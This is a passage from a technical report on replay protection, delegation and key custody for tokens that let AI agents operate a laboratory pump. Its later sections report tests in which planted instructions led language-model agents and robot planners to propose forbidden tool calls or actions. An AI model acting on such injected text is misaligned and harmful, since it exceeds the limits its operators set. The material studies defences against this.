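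### A clock used as a counter in MAVLink 2

Drones and their ground stations commonly exchange messages using the MAVLink protocol. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how version 2 adds 13 bytes to each message: a link number, a 48-bit timestamp and a 48-bit authenticating value. MAVLink calls this value a signature, but it is a MAC because both sides compute it with the same secret key. It is the first 48 bits of a SHA-256 hash of the key followed by the message. Putting the key first would permit a length-extension attack if the whole hash were visible, but the attacker never sees the other 208 bits.

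The timestamp counts units of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015 and will not run out until 2104. A sender must raise it by at least one unit for each message, even if its clock has not moved. The receiver keeps the last timestamp for each stream of messages and rejects a message with a smaller one. It should also reject an equal timestamp, or a copy of the latest message would pass. Each combination of sending system, component and link is a separate stream. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* explains that without the link number, an attacker could record a request to disarm the drone on one radio link and replay it on another.

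A receiver that enforces strict ordering drops messages that the network delivers out of order. If messages 1 to 5 arrive as 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, it drops message 3. *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, a discussion on the forum of the ArduPilot drone software, includes a proposal to accept messages up to ten seconds out of date. On its own, this would let an attacker repeat anything sent in the last ten seconds, so the receiver would also have to record which messages it had accepted. One participant recommends keeping the strict rule on ordinary radio links.

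Restarts are harder to handle because a drone may have no clock that runs while the power is off. MAVLink therefore recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute. At startup, the drone uses the later of the saved timestamp and its system clock. It moves this timestamp forward when it gets the time from GPS or receives a correctly signed message with a later timestamp. If it has no record of a stream, it accepts a first message with a timestamp up to one minute behind its own.

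PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, saves the timestamp when someone installs a key and again when the system shuts down properly, according to its documentation, *MAVLink Message Signing*. But most users turn a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved timestamp is usually still the one from when the key was installed, and the drone returns to it at each restart. Until the drone learns the correct time, messages recorded since the key was installed can look new.

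A device can err on the safer side by starting from a value that is too high. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which discusses sequence numbers in licences for AI chips, suggests rounding a counter up each time the chip starts. The pump could save only every thousandth value and add 1,000 to the saved number at startup. If it had saved 1,000 and then lost power at 1,203, it would restart at 2,000. It would refuse up to 797 tokens that nobody had used, but it would never accept an old one. The issuer would then need an authenticated report of the new value, which should include a nonce that the issuer chose so that nobody can substitute an old report.

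### Payment mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets an AI agent pay for things while its user is away. The agent carries a mandate, a digitally signed message that authorizes a specific checkout or payment within narrow limits. Each mandate has an expiry time and is bound to a key.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, eBay, February 2026) identifies two checks that the AP2 specification does not require. The first is that a mandate is used only once before it expires. The second is that, at the moment of payment, the mandate belongs to the merchant being paid, which matters when several merchants share a payment processor. The specification mentions mismatched merchants as a risk but leaves the check to whoever deploys the system. Agents can reuse a mandate without any attacker,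 because their software often retries a request when a reply is late, or runs the same task twice in parallel.

Lan and colleagues built a verifier that sits between the agents and the merchant. It checks the mandate's signature and age, then hashes the request's task, agent, merchant and permitted scope and compares the result with a hash inside the signed mandate. Finally, it looks up the mandate's nonce and records it in one indivisible step, so that two copies arriving together cannot both pass. Because the nonce comes with the mandate rather than from the verifier, the verifier must store every nonce it has seen until its mandate can no longer be valid.

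A simulation with a mock merchant tested this design against three attacks: repeating a mandate in its original context, using it in a different context, and redirecting it. A baseline verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of them, while the new verifier stopped them all without rejecting a valid request. That result was almost certain in advance, because the attacks exploited the absence of checks that only the new verifier had. The more informative result is that neither new check was enough alone. Recording nonces stopped only the repeats in the original context, and comparing contexts stopped only the other two attacks. The pump likewise needs both a device number and a counter in its token.

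The new checks added little processing time. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, or 3.72 in a separate timing breakdown. Checking the signature, which the baseline also does, took 2.5 milliseconds of that.

The evidence on memory is weaker. Lan and colleagues report that the record of nonces levelled off at about 12 MB, and conclude that its size depends on peak activity rather than the total number of transactions. But the test lasted only ten seconds, so the record could not exceed 100,000 nonces, however long the verifier kept them. At the same rate, their recommended 60-second window would eventually hold 600,000 nonces, or about 72 MB. That is six times the measured peak, though a server can easily hold it in memory.

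They warn that a verifier with a slow clock may reject valid mandates, but under their published rule a slow clock makes mandates last longer, because the rule subtracts the mandate's timestamp from the verifier's time. A slow clock can also allow a mandate to be reused. If the verifier's clock is 5 seconds slow, a new mandate remains valid there for 65 seconds, but the verifier deletes its nonce 60 seconds after first use, so a copy would pass in the last 5 seconds. The verifier must therefore keep each nonce until the mandate has expired by the slowest clock it allows for.

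The design's formula for the context hash joins four fields without marking where each one ends, so a programmer who copied it literally could give two contexts the same hash. The verifier also depends on the issuer having put a nonce and a context hash in the signed mandate, although Lan and colleagues say that AP2's mandate format need not change. They acknowledge that the verifier cannot stop a harmful purchase if someone manipulates an agent into obtaining a valid mandate for it.

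Accepting each mandate only once also creates a problem for honest agents. If the merchant takes the payment but its reply gets lost, the agent's retry looks like a replay. The verifier can store each payment's result with its nonce and return that result when the agent retries, instead of processing the payment again. But if the verifier crashed partway through a payment, it may not know the result.

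### Saving the counter before the motor starts

The pump has the same problem when the power fails. Suppose it has stored 811 and receives token 812. It must save the new number and run the motor, and it can do either first.

If the pump runs the motor before saving 812, a power failure between the two steps can leave 40 mL in the beaker and 811 still in memory. When the power returns, the same token passes again and the pump delivers another 40 mL. An attacker who controls the power supply could repeat this until the token expired or the reagent ran out. The nonce in the pump's full design would prevent this, but a pump that relied on the counter alone would be vulnerable.

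If the pump saves 812 first and loses power before the motor starts, the agent loses its token and receives no reagent. If the power fails during dispensing, the beaker may hold only 17 mL, and the agent can't use the same token to request the other 23 mL. In both cases the token can't release more than 40 mL. Saving first is safer because dispensed reagent can't be returned to the bottle, while the agent can ask the issuer for another token.

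This guarantees that the pump acts on each token at most once. Guaranteeing "exactly once" would require the pump to change its memory and move the liquid in one indivisible step, and no such step exists. If the stored value is 812 after a power cut, the beaker could hold 0 mL, 17 mL or 40 mL, so someone has to measure the liquid before deciding whether to approve more.

Idempotent actions avoid this problem because repeating them has no further effect. For example, a controller can safely retry a command to close a valve, since closing a valve that is already closed changes nothing. Dispensing 40 mL is not idempotent, but filling a beaker on a scale until it contains 40 mL comes close, as long as nobody empties the beaker between attempts.

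The pump must also wait until the number has reached permanent storage. Many storage devices report a write as finished while the data are still in a buffer that a power cut would erase. A power cut during a write can also damage the number. MAVLink recommends keeping two copies of its timestamp, overwriting the smaller and reading the larger, to prevent conflicts between programs. The same arrangement preserves the last good value through a power cut if each copy has a checksum to detect a half-written number.

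### Rollback

None of this helps against a rollback, in which an attacker restores the pump's storage to an earlier state. Encrypting the file or adding a tag does not prevent the attack, because the old file is genuine and its tag is correct.

Protected processors have the same weakness. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program and its secrets from the other software on the machine. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that this protection applies only while the program is running, and that someone can replace its saved state once the power is off. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an account that contains 300 and pays out 100 and then 200. An attacker who restarts the program with its first saved state can make the account pay out the same money again.

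The usual remedy is a hardware counter that can only increase. The program increments the counter whenever it saves its state and includes the new value in the file. At startup, it compares the two values, and an older file will contain a lower number. A crash between incrementing the counter and saving the file can also leave them unequal, so the designer must decide how the program should handle a mismatch. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a fast scheme that assumes every system crash is an attack, which would cause false alarms for a pump in a building with unreliable electricity.

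Several kinds of hardware can provide the counter. Most modern PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with counters that only rise. Replay-protected flash, a reserved area of an ordinary memory chip, uses the same methods as the pump's token. The chip shares a key with the processor, accepts a write only with a valid tag and the current counter value, and includes the processor's nonce in its reply to a read. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the TEE that Matetic and colleagues studied, once offered its own counters.

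*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduced the hardware to little more than a counter and a key. A computer gives the device a hash of a message and a new counter value, which the device authenticates together with the old value. The device never authenticates a second message for the same new value. To handle power cuts, it puts the authenticated statement in a short queue, then raises the counter, and only then releases the statement. If the power fails before the counter rises, the device deletes the statement at startup. If it fails afterwards, the computer can retrieve the statement from the queue.

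*CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data in cloud computing, compares the speed and lifetime of several counters. The table combines its flash figures with those from the other works.

| Counter | Time for one increase | Increases before it stops working | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 80–250 ms | About 1.05 million | Matetic and colleagues |
| TPM | About 25 ms, or about 100 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | *CRISP*; *Trust Management as a Service* for the slower figure |
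| Replay-protected flash | About 20 ms | 2³² − 1 | *CRISP* |
| TrInc on a smart card | 129 ms with a shared key, 230 ms with a private key | Depends on the card's memory | Levin and colleagues |
| ROTE on a local network | 1–2 ms | No hardware counter to wear out | Matetic and colleagues |

The figure of 2³² − 1 for flash is the largest number that fits in a 32-bit counter. Probably nobody has tested a chip that far, since this would take almost three years of continuous writing. Any of these counters would be fast enough for the pump, because a delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters before a 20-second dose. At 100 doses a day, even a TPM that failed after 300,000 increases would last eight years. If the pump also recorded every millilitre in the counter to enforce a spending limit, the same TPM would wear out in 75 days.

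Busy systems do not have this margin. Matetic and colleagues calculate that a program that increased an SGX counter every 250 milliseconds would wear it out within days. According to Intel's developer guide for programs on its security processor, each program is limited to 100 increases until the machine restarts or 24 hours pass, to preserve the flash memory. Matetic and colleagues also found that removing the main board's battery or reinstalling Intel's supporting software deleted all the SGX counters. Intel later said that its SGX software for Linux did not include the counter functions, and that some cloud providers used a TPM instead.

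### Sharing the counter among several machines

ROTE avoids slow flash memory by storing each machine's counter on a group of other machines. When a protected program saves its state, it sends the new counter value to the group, and after a restart it retrieves the latest value from them. To tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unreachable ones, the group needs *f* + 2*u* + 1 members, so tolerating one of each takes four machines. An attacker can still defeat this protection by resetting the whole group to its initial state. A laboratory that used this method should therefore not put every member on the same electricity supply or under the same administrator.

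*Rollbaccine* (2025) adds rollback protection to existing software by copying disk writes to other machines, without requiring changes to the application. It reduced performance by at most 19% in most tests, but a simulated mail server, which repeatedly forces data to permanent storage, lost 71% of its throughput. A verifier that saves its counter before every action forces writes in the same way, so its slowdown will probably be closer to the mail server's. Keshavarzi and colleagues present an algorithm that lets a group of machines recover after rollbacks without hardware counters or durable storage, provided that rollbacks do not happen too often.

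Designers can reduce this overhead by protecting several changes at once. *CVM-Store* (2026) does this for confidential virtual machines, which are whole virtual computers inside a TEE and have no monotonic counters of their own. It groups changes into periods and registers each period with an outside trusted service. A crash can lose at most one period of changes in its stricter mode and two in its faster mode. A malicious host can also return the machine to the last registered period. This may be acceptable for a document store, but in the pump it would let an attacker repeat any dose from the unregistered period. The pump should therefore register each new counter value before it starts the motor.

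Even hardware intended to hold secrets does not always detect a rollback. *Hello Again* (2026) tested nine computers with a firmware TPM, which runs on the main processor and keeps its state in a separate flash chip. Two of the nine did not detect that their stored state was out of date. That state includes the count of failed attempts used to limit PIN guessing, so a rollback can give an attacker more guesses. Replay-protected counters are an optional feature of these flash chips, and some computers detected the rollback without one. A laboratory therefore cannot tell from a parts list whether its pump would detect a rollback, and has to test the finished controller.

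## Limiting what a token permits and narrowing it when it is passed on

A counter or a nonce stops the pump from accepting the same token twice. The harm one accepted token can do depends on its limits, and some limits work only if the controller keeps a record of what it has already dispensed.

### Limits in the token and limits in memory

| Limit | For the pump | What the controller needs besides the token and the request |
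|---|---|---|
| Target | Pump 17 only | Its own device number |
| Action | Dispense from line 3 | Nothing |
| Parameter range | At most 40 mL | Nothing |
| Time | Two minutes from issue | A correct clock |
| Number of uses | One | A stored record of the tokens it has accepted |
| Total amount | 100 mL a day | A stored running total |

The controller can check the target, action and parameter range without remembering earlier jobs, so an attacker cannot weaken these checks by restoring an old copy of its storage. Limits on the number of uses and the total amount depend on stored records, which need the same protection against rollback as a counter. Better cryptography does not remove this need; even the proofs of policy compliance that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose leave replay protection to a separate check that relies on stored state.

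A limit on one parameter may achieve little if the agent can add others. A request for 40 mL with the extra instruction "repeat 10 times" would satisfy a limit on volume alone. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, addresses this with two rules that apply once a token restricts any parameter of a tool. The verifier must refuse a request that contains a parameter the token does not list. It must also refuse a request that omits a restricted parameter, since the tool might otherwise use a default that nobody approved. However, a token that lists a tool with no restrictions permits any parameters.

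Actions that each stay within their limit can also add up to a large total. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), another IETF draft, gives the example of a travel-booking agent that may spend up to $500 per transaction and act ten times an hour, with a token valid for eight hours. The agent could spend $40,000 without exceeding any of these limits. The draft requires a verifier to refuse a token with a mandatory hourly limit if the verifier cannot keep the necessary count. But the example marks its hourly limit as optional, so a verifier that does not recognise that kind of limit may ignore it, leaving no cap on the total.

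A limit on the number of uses also treats a 1 mL dose and a 40 mL dose alike. *Insuring Every Action* instead deducts a charge from a reserve for each risky action. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' requested authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units across its four test settings, so a budget that suits one kind of work may be far too large or too small for another. Payments below a fixed cap are not charged, which seems to give an agent a reason to split a large refund into small ones. The framework relies on a companion paper to show that splitting gains nothing within a single budget.

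### Two controllers and one allowance

Suppose a token allows 100 mL in total from either of two pumps, and the network fails. The agent presents the token to one pump, which has no record of it, dispenses 100 mL and saves the new total. The agent then presents it to the other pump, which cannot get the first pump's total and dispenses another 100 mL. Each controller enforced the limit correctly, but together they released 200 mL, and ten disconnected pumps that accept the same token could release a litre.

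The issuer can prevent this by splitting the allowance into two tokens of 50 mL, one for each pump. The total can never exceed 100 mL, but a job that needs 70 mL from one pump fails even if the other pump's 50 mL is unused. The issuer can also name a single pump, as the device field in the example token does. If that pump breaks down, the issuer must wait for the token to expire before it can safely move the allowance to another pump.

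With a shared record, each pump reserves its dose from a central total before starting the motor. This wastes no allowance, but the pumps stop if the network fails. As a compromise, the central record can allocate 10 mL to each pump at a time, so that a pump can keep running briefly during an outage and the total still stays within 100 mL. The laboratory could also put only 100 mL of reagent in a bottle that supplies both pumps.

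The same problem arises when an agent shares its allowance with other agents. In an example from *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a user gives a coordinating agent $5,000 for a holiday, and the coordinator passes $1,500 to an agent that books flights. If the only rule is that no agent may pass on more than it received, the coordinator could give $5,000 each to the flight, hotel and car agents, or $15,000 in all. Enforcing the user's limit requires adding up the shares or deducting all spending from one balance.

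### How macaroons let a holder narrow a token

A coordinator that wants to give an assistant agent a smaller allowance could ask the issuer for a new token, but the issuer may be busy or unreachable. The laboratory could instead give every agent the key *K* so that each could write narrower tokens, but then any of them could also write wider ones. As *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) points out, a valid HMAC shows that someone with the key made the message, but not that the message still matches what the original issuer approved.

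Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, solved this with a chain of HMACs in which each tag becomes the key for the next:

T₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Tᵢ = HMAC(Tᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

Here, id is a public identifier that the verifier uses to select the key. The token, called a macaroon, contains the identifier, the restrictions in order, and only the last tag.

Suppose the issuer adds the restrictions "pump 17" and "at most 100 mL". It computes T₀, T₁ and T₂ and gives the coordinator the macaroon with T₂. To limit its assistant to 40 mL, the coordinator computes T₃ = HMAC(T₂, "at most 40 mL"). It sends the assistant the identifier, all three restrictions and T₃, but not T₂. The pump recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with T₃. It then checks the request against every restriction.

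The assistant would need T₂ to remove the 40 mL restriction or change it to 400 mL. It has only T₃, and recovering the key from an HMAC tag is infeasible. The assistant can add a fourth restriction, "at most 400 mL", but this has no effect because the 40 mL restriction still applies. The coordinator still has T₂, so it can use the wider macaroon itself. If the pump records usage by identifier, doses for both agents count towards the same total, and together they cannot take more than 100 mL from that pump.

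The pump needs *K* because the chain starts with it, and anything that has *K* can create a macaroon with no restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that the only real advantages of macaroons over older public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. A macaroon's tag must also stay secret, because anyone who copies T₃ can use the macaroon or narrow it further.

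Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation to be restrictions that require proof from another service. For example, a macaroon might work only with a fresh statement from the laboratory's booking system that a trained person is in the room. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) notes that restrictions can reveal private information. A restriction that names a patient's sample discloses the name to every agent that handles the token. Macaroons have no official standard, and Madden (2024) calls the most common software library for them quirky and not widely liked.

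*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons for groups of cooperating agents. A central service chooses permissions for a user's request and creates the macaroon, which the agents then narrow among themselves. Narrowing a macaroon was about 30 times faster than using OAuth Token Exchange, a standard in which agents ask a central server for each narrower token. But only the central service has the root key, so every service that receives a macaroon must send it to the central service for checking. During an outage, agents could still pass macaroons on but could not use them.

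The central service chooses permissions by comparing the user's words with descriptions of what each permission allows. In tests, it chose exactly the right permissions for about 90% of requests. In the remaining cases, the macaroon starts with the wrong permissions. Agents can only narrow a macaroon, so they cannot add a missing permission.

### Public-key successors

The Biscuit token format replaces the chain of HMACs with a chain of signatures. The issuer signs a first block, which contains a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key with the token. To add a restriction, the holder uses that private key to sign another block containing another new public key, then passes on the token with only the newest private key. The next holder can't remove the added block without the earlier private key. The pump can check the whole chain with only the issuer's public key.

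*Vouchsafe* (2026) describes how Biscuit expresses its restrictions in a small logic language that the verifier evaluates locally. Veski and colleagues rejected Biscuit because signatures take longer to process than HMACs and its tokens are larger. The extra time and size matter for agents that exchange messages constantly, but hardly at all for a pump that takes 20 seconds to deliver a dose. The pump gains more from not storing a key that can approve its own requests.

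In Niyikiza's draft, which dates from March 2026 and was due to lapse that September unless revised, each token names its holder's public key and restates everything the holder may do. To delegate, the holder signs a new token that names the next holder's key and includes a hash of the parent token. Without using the network, the verifier follows the chain back to a root key it trusts and checks that each token permits no more than its parent.

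Adding a restriction to a macaroon can never widen what it permits, because all earlier restrictions still apply. Under the draft, however, the verifier must check whether one set of permissions fits inside another, and a programming error in that check could let a token gain permissions. The draft limits this risk by using simple types of restriction that software can compare directly, such as numerical ranges. For example, a range up to 40 fits inside a range up to 100.

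The draft also separates tokens for delegating from tokens for using tools, and requires a new key whenever a chain switches between the two. This is meant to stop an agent that plans work from also carrying it out. But one program can hold two keys, so the rule alone does not ensure that different programs plan the work and carry it out.

*AgentCap* has a stricter rule. If a parent token permits action *a* on resource *r* with call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, a token derived from it must satisfy:

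a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The rule is easy to check, and every chain ends because the depth falls at each step. But the action and resource must stay the same and the budget counts calls, so the rule cannot narrow permission to dispense 100 mL to permission to dispense 40 mL. The rule also compares each child token only with its parent, so a parent with three calls could give three to each of two workers unless the gateway deducts all their calls from one balance.

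### What AgentCap achieved in tests

*AgentCap* adds other checks to these limits before it issues a token, including one on where an argument came from. The system refuses a payment if the account number appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, but allows it if the user's own instructions contain the number.

The evaluation used AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks), two sets of simulated tasks that test whether planted text can make an agent misuse its tools.

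| Test and model | Successful attacks without *AgentCap* | Successful attacks with *AgentCap* | Drop in tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 percentage points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the attacks that still succeeded aimed only to make the agent write certain text, which a check on tools cannot prevent. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or reached a protected argument through a data source that nobody had marked as untrusted. In a smaller test, a system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out, because those limits cannot distinguish an attacker's call from a legitimate one. *AgentCap* blocked all three malicious calls.

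These results are promising but probably better than a laboratory would get in practice. The researchers ran each condition once, so they could not measure variation between runs. They wrote the policies after reading the tests' tool descriptions and user tasks, although they did not change the policies once the runs began. A laboratory cannot read its agents' tasks in advance, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work or leave more gaps. The researchers also assumed that attackers could not compromise the policy engine or bypass the gateway.

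### Stolen tokens and proof of possession

The pump's token, macaroons and Biscuit tokens are normally bearer tokens. Proof of possession makes a stolen copy useless without a private key that the token identifies. The IETF standardised a common method for web services in 2023 as RFC 9449, known as DPoP. It works as follows:

1. The agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof that contains its public key, the web address and method of the request, the time and a random identifier.
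3. The issuer checks the proof and puts a hash of the public key in the token.
4. For each later request, the agent sends the token with a new proof, which also includes a hash of the token.
5. The verifier checks the proof's signature and compares the hash of its public key with the hash in the token. It also checks that the address, method and token hash match the request and that the proof is recent.

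The verifier can record the random identifiers to reject repeated proofs. It can also supply a nonce that the next proof must contain, which stops an attacker with temporary access to the agent from preparing proofs for later use.

A DPoP proof does not cover the request body, so an attacker who intercepts an unused proof and its token could attach different parameters, although those parameters would still have to satisfy the token's limits. Proof of possession also does not protect against a manipulated agent, because the agent has the key and will sign whatever request the attacker leads it to make.

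The laboratory could adapt the method by adding a 32-byte hash of the agent's public key to *m*. The agent would then sign the pump's nonce together with a hash of the token and the requested volume. This would close the gap the laboratory accepted when it left the agent's name out of the token, but an agent could no longer share its permission by forwarding a copy. Niyikiza's draft requires proof of possession and handles sharing by naming the new holder's key in each derived token. Macaroons can also use proof of possession because, as Madden notes, a holder can add a restriction that names a key.

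### Revoking a token before it expires

A laboratory may need to cancel a token because an agent has misbehaved or somebody has stolen its key. An offline verifier cannot receive the cancellation, so every method of revocation is a compromise between cancelling tokens quickly and letting verifiers work without the network.

| Method | How long a revoked token can keep working | During an outage |
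|---|---|---|
| Five-minute lifetime | Up to five minutes, plus any clock error | Work stops within about five minutes, as tokens expire |
| Revocation list that the verifier downloads hourly | Up to an hour | The verifier must either stop or rely on an old list |
| Online check before each action | Almost no time | No action can start unless the verifier skips the check |

Short lifetimes require the least infrastructure, but an agent with five-minute tokens must renew them 96 times in an eight-hour day. An online check adds a network round trip to every action, and if the verifier skips the check during an outage, attackers have a reason to cause one. None of these methods stops a dose that has already begun. If a revocation arrives after the pump has delivered 10 mL, the pump will deliver the other 30 mL unless the controller checks for revocation messages while the motor runs.

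Delegation complicates revocation because cancelling a coordinator's token should also cancel every token derived from it. *AgentCap* checks every token in the chain for revocation each time an agent uses one. The crypto-bound token proposal suggests a similar check, which takes longer as the chain grows. It also mentions a cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that lets a verifier check that a token is still valid without downloading a full list. The proposal describes the cryptography as complex to manage and does not test any of these options.

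*AgentCap* can also revoke tokens automatically. It gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after each rejected request. Three rejections in a row remove all the agent's permissions, so an attacker could shut down an honest agent by planting text that provokes three bad requests in a row. Even after a single rejection, an agent would need 79 normal actions to return to 0.8, the score that the sample banking policy requires for a payment.

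The argument for offline tokens is strongest where connections are unreliable or agents delegate often. Niyikiza objects that having a central server approve every delegation makes every decision, and so all the work, depend on that server. The crypto-bound token proposal favours central checks, arguing that networks are now so widely available that prompt revocation is usually worth the extra delay. A central service can also keep one total for several controllers, which no disconnected controller can do.

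The pump's design already includes a central check, because the issuer approves each dose after the pump has chosen its nonce. If the laboratory tells the issuer to stop approving an agent's requests, any token the agent already has expires within two minutes, so a revocation list would add little. A list would matter much more if the issuer handed out a day's tokens each morning, because those tokens would have to remain valid until evening.

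### Signed mission limits for robots

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies similar limits to robots whose plans come from a language model. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, required conditions, an expiry and a nonce. A gate outside the language model compares every proposed action with the signed mission. Text seen by the robot's camera can influence the plan but cannot change the mission. A separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both gates allow the action.

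In 240 trials, the models received instructions from untrusted sources meant to change the mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed a forbidden action in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of its 120. The gate rejected all 109. In a separate test, it rejected eleven hand-written actions that were physically safe but outside the mission, all of which the safety gate alone had accepted.

A fixed check against a signed destination should reject every other destination, so these results mainly show that the software translated the models' plans correctly. The evidence on usefulness is limited. The system accepted all seven legitimate actions in the hand-written test, but with so small a sample, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as about 35%. The experiment also used symbolic actions, with no robot or simulator.

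The gate depends on the mission being encoded correctly. In one early failure, the operator meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but the encoded mission omitted that condition. The gate therefore accepted an unnecessary return, and it rejected the same action once the researchers added the condition.

### The verifier's checks in order

Chepuri and Srivastava's gate checks the signature before it relies on anything in the mission, and updates its records before it permits the action. The pump should do the same. If any check fails, it refuses the request and keeps the motor off. It can record the reason in its log but give the agent the same short reply every time, so that an attacker cannot use the replies to discover which part of a request failed. The complete sequence is:

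1. Copy the token and request into memory that other software cannot change. Check that the length is correct, the version is one the pump supports, and no field appears twice.
2. Compute the tag over the bytes exactly as they arrived and compare it in constant time. For a signed token, check every signature back to the trusted root key.
3. Check that the token names this pump and an action that the pump can perform.
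4. Check that the nonce is one the pump is waiting for, the counter is higher than the stored value, the token has not expired, and the policy version is current.
5. If the token names a holder's key, check the holder's signature over the nonce, the token's hash and the requested volume.
6. If the laboratory uses revocation, check this token and every token from which it was derived.
7. Check the request against every limit in the token, including any that holders added. Refuse the request if the pump does not understand a limit, or if the request contains a parameter that the token does not cover.
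8. If the token includes hashes of a programme or calibration table, compare them with the copies that the pump will use.
9. Add the requested volume to the stored total and check that the result is within the allowance. Keep other requests waiting until the next step is complete, or two requests for 60 mL could both pass against an allowance of 100 mL.
10. Save the new counter and total, erase the nonce, and wait until the data have reached permanent storage. Only then allow the motor to start.

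## Who holds the key and what each compromise allows

Checking a tag takes the same *K* as making one, so software that takes over the pump can make a valid tag for 400 mL. Designers have several ways around this problem, which differ mainly in which machine an attacker has to break into to forge a token.

### Five places to put the key

The simplest arrangement is a shared key, *K*. The issuing software keeps *K* in its memory, the pump's controller keeps a copy in a file, and neither machine needs special hardware. An attacker can take *K* from either machine, from a backup, or from the laptop a technician used to install it.

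With self-issued tokens, only a protected chip in the pump holds *K*. The chip generates the key itself, so the key never has to be copied or delivered. It makes a token when its own conditions hold, for example when a technician turns a key switch wired to the chip, and checks the token when someone presents it later. Software only stores and carries the token. The chip could instead record the approval in its own memory, but such chips have little memory, whereas a token can be stored on any untrusted disk. TPMs use the same idea. After checking a signature, a TPM can issue a ticket, an HMAC made with a secret that only that TPM has, and later accept the ticket as proof that it did the check. The drawback for the pump is that the chip has little information to act on. It can read a switch, a flow sensor or its own counter, but it can't check whether the experiment uses this reagent.

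A verify-only copy of *K* keeps the authorization decision with the issuer. The issuer and the pump each hold *K* in protected hardware, and a setting in the pump's hardware lets software check tags but not make them.

With a signature, the issuer's hardware holds a private key and the pump holds the matching public key. If the private key is split, three parties each hold a share, and signing requires any two of them to cooperate. The pump still needs only one public key.

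In the table, "yes" means the attacker can make tokens for any action, on any computer, until the laboratory replaces the key. "Can ask" means the attacker can't copy the key but can send requests to the hardware that holds it. The damage depends on what that hardware checks before it responds.

| Compromised part | Shared key | Self-issued tokens | Verify-only copy | Signature | Split key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
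| Agent | No | No | No | No | No |
| Issuing software | Yes | Can ask | Can ask | Can ask | No, with one share |
| Issuing hardware | Yes | Yes, for this pump (the same chip issues and checks) | Yes | Yes | No, with one share |
| Verifier software | Yes | Can ask | No, if the hardware enforces the setting | No, unless it can replace the public key | No, unless it can replace the public key |
| Verifier hardware | Yes | Yes, for this pump | Yes, for every pump with the same key | Only for this pump, by replacing the public key | Only for this pump, by replacing the public key |

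The table covers only forgery. It leaves out harmful requests that the issuer approves, and commands that the pump's software sends directly to the motor.

A public key isn't secret, but the pump has to protect it from change. An attacker who replaces it with their own public key can sign tokens that this pump will accept, although every other pump will reject them. The controller should keep the public key in memory that its ordinary software cannot write to.

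### What makes a key verify-only

HMAC and CMAC use the same key to make and check tags. When software asks verify-only hardware to check a tag, the hardware computes the correct tag from *K* and the message, compares it with the one it received, and outputs only "match" or "no match". If compromised software submits a request for 400 mL with 32 random bytes as the tag, the chip briefly holds the correct tag for that request. The software doesn't get it because the chip is designed not to output it. A pump that checks signatures never computes a valid signature for the request, so the attacker can't extract one from it.

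Small leaks can therefore undo the restriction. If the hardware stops comparing at the first wrong byte, software can use the timing attack on tag comparison to recover a full tag in a few thousand tries. If the software can choose how many bits to compare, it can recover a 16-byte tag in 128 checks by having the chip check one bit, then two, then three, and learning one more bit each time. Arm's *Message authentication codes (MAC)*, a chapter of version 1.0 of its PSA Crypto programming interface, gives each shortened length its own algorithm identifier, and a key works only with algorithms that its policy permits. A policy that permits only full-length tags therefore prevents the bit-by-bit attack. Arm also tells implementers to make their best effort to compare tags in constant time.

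The same interface lets a program compute a tag only with a key that has the flag PSA_KEY_USAGE_SIGN_MESSAGE, and check one only with a key that has PSA_KEY_USAGE_VERIFY_MESSAGE. The pump's key would have only the verify flag. The protection depends on where the code that implements the interface runs. Some products include it as an ordinary library in the application, where the flags catch programming mistakes but don't stop an attacker who can read the application's memory.

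The car industry's older standard provides no way to limit a general-purpose key to checking MACs. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Hardware Extensions* (2021) describes SHE, a block on a microcontroller that stores AES keys and uses them on behalf of the main processor. It republishes version 1.1 of a specification that carmakers had by 2009. Each general-purpose key has a flag that selects either encryption and decryption, or making and checking MACs. AUTOSAR's *List of known Issues of Secure Hardware Extensions* (2024) contains seven corrections, all from 2009, and none adds a check-only option.

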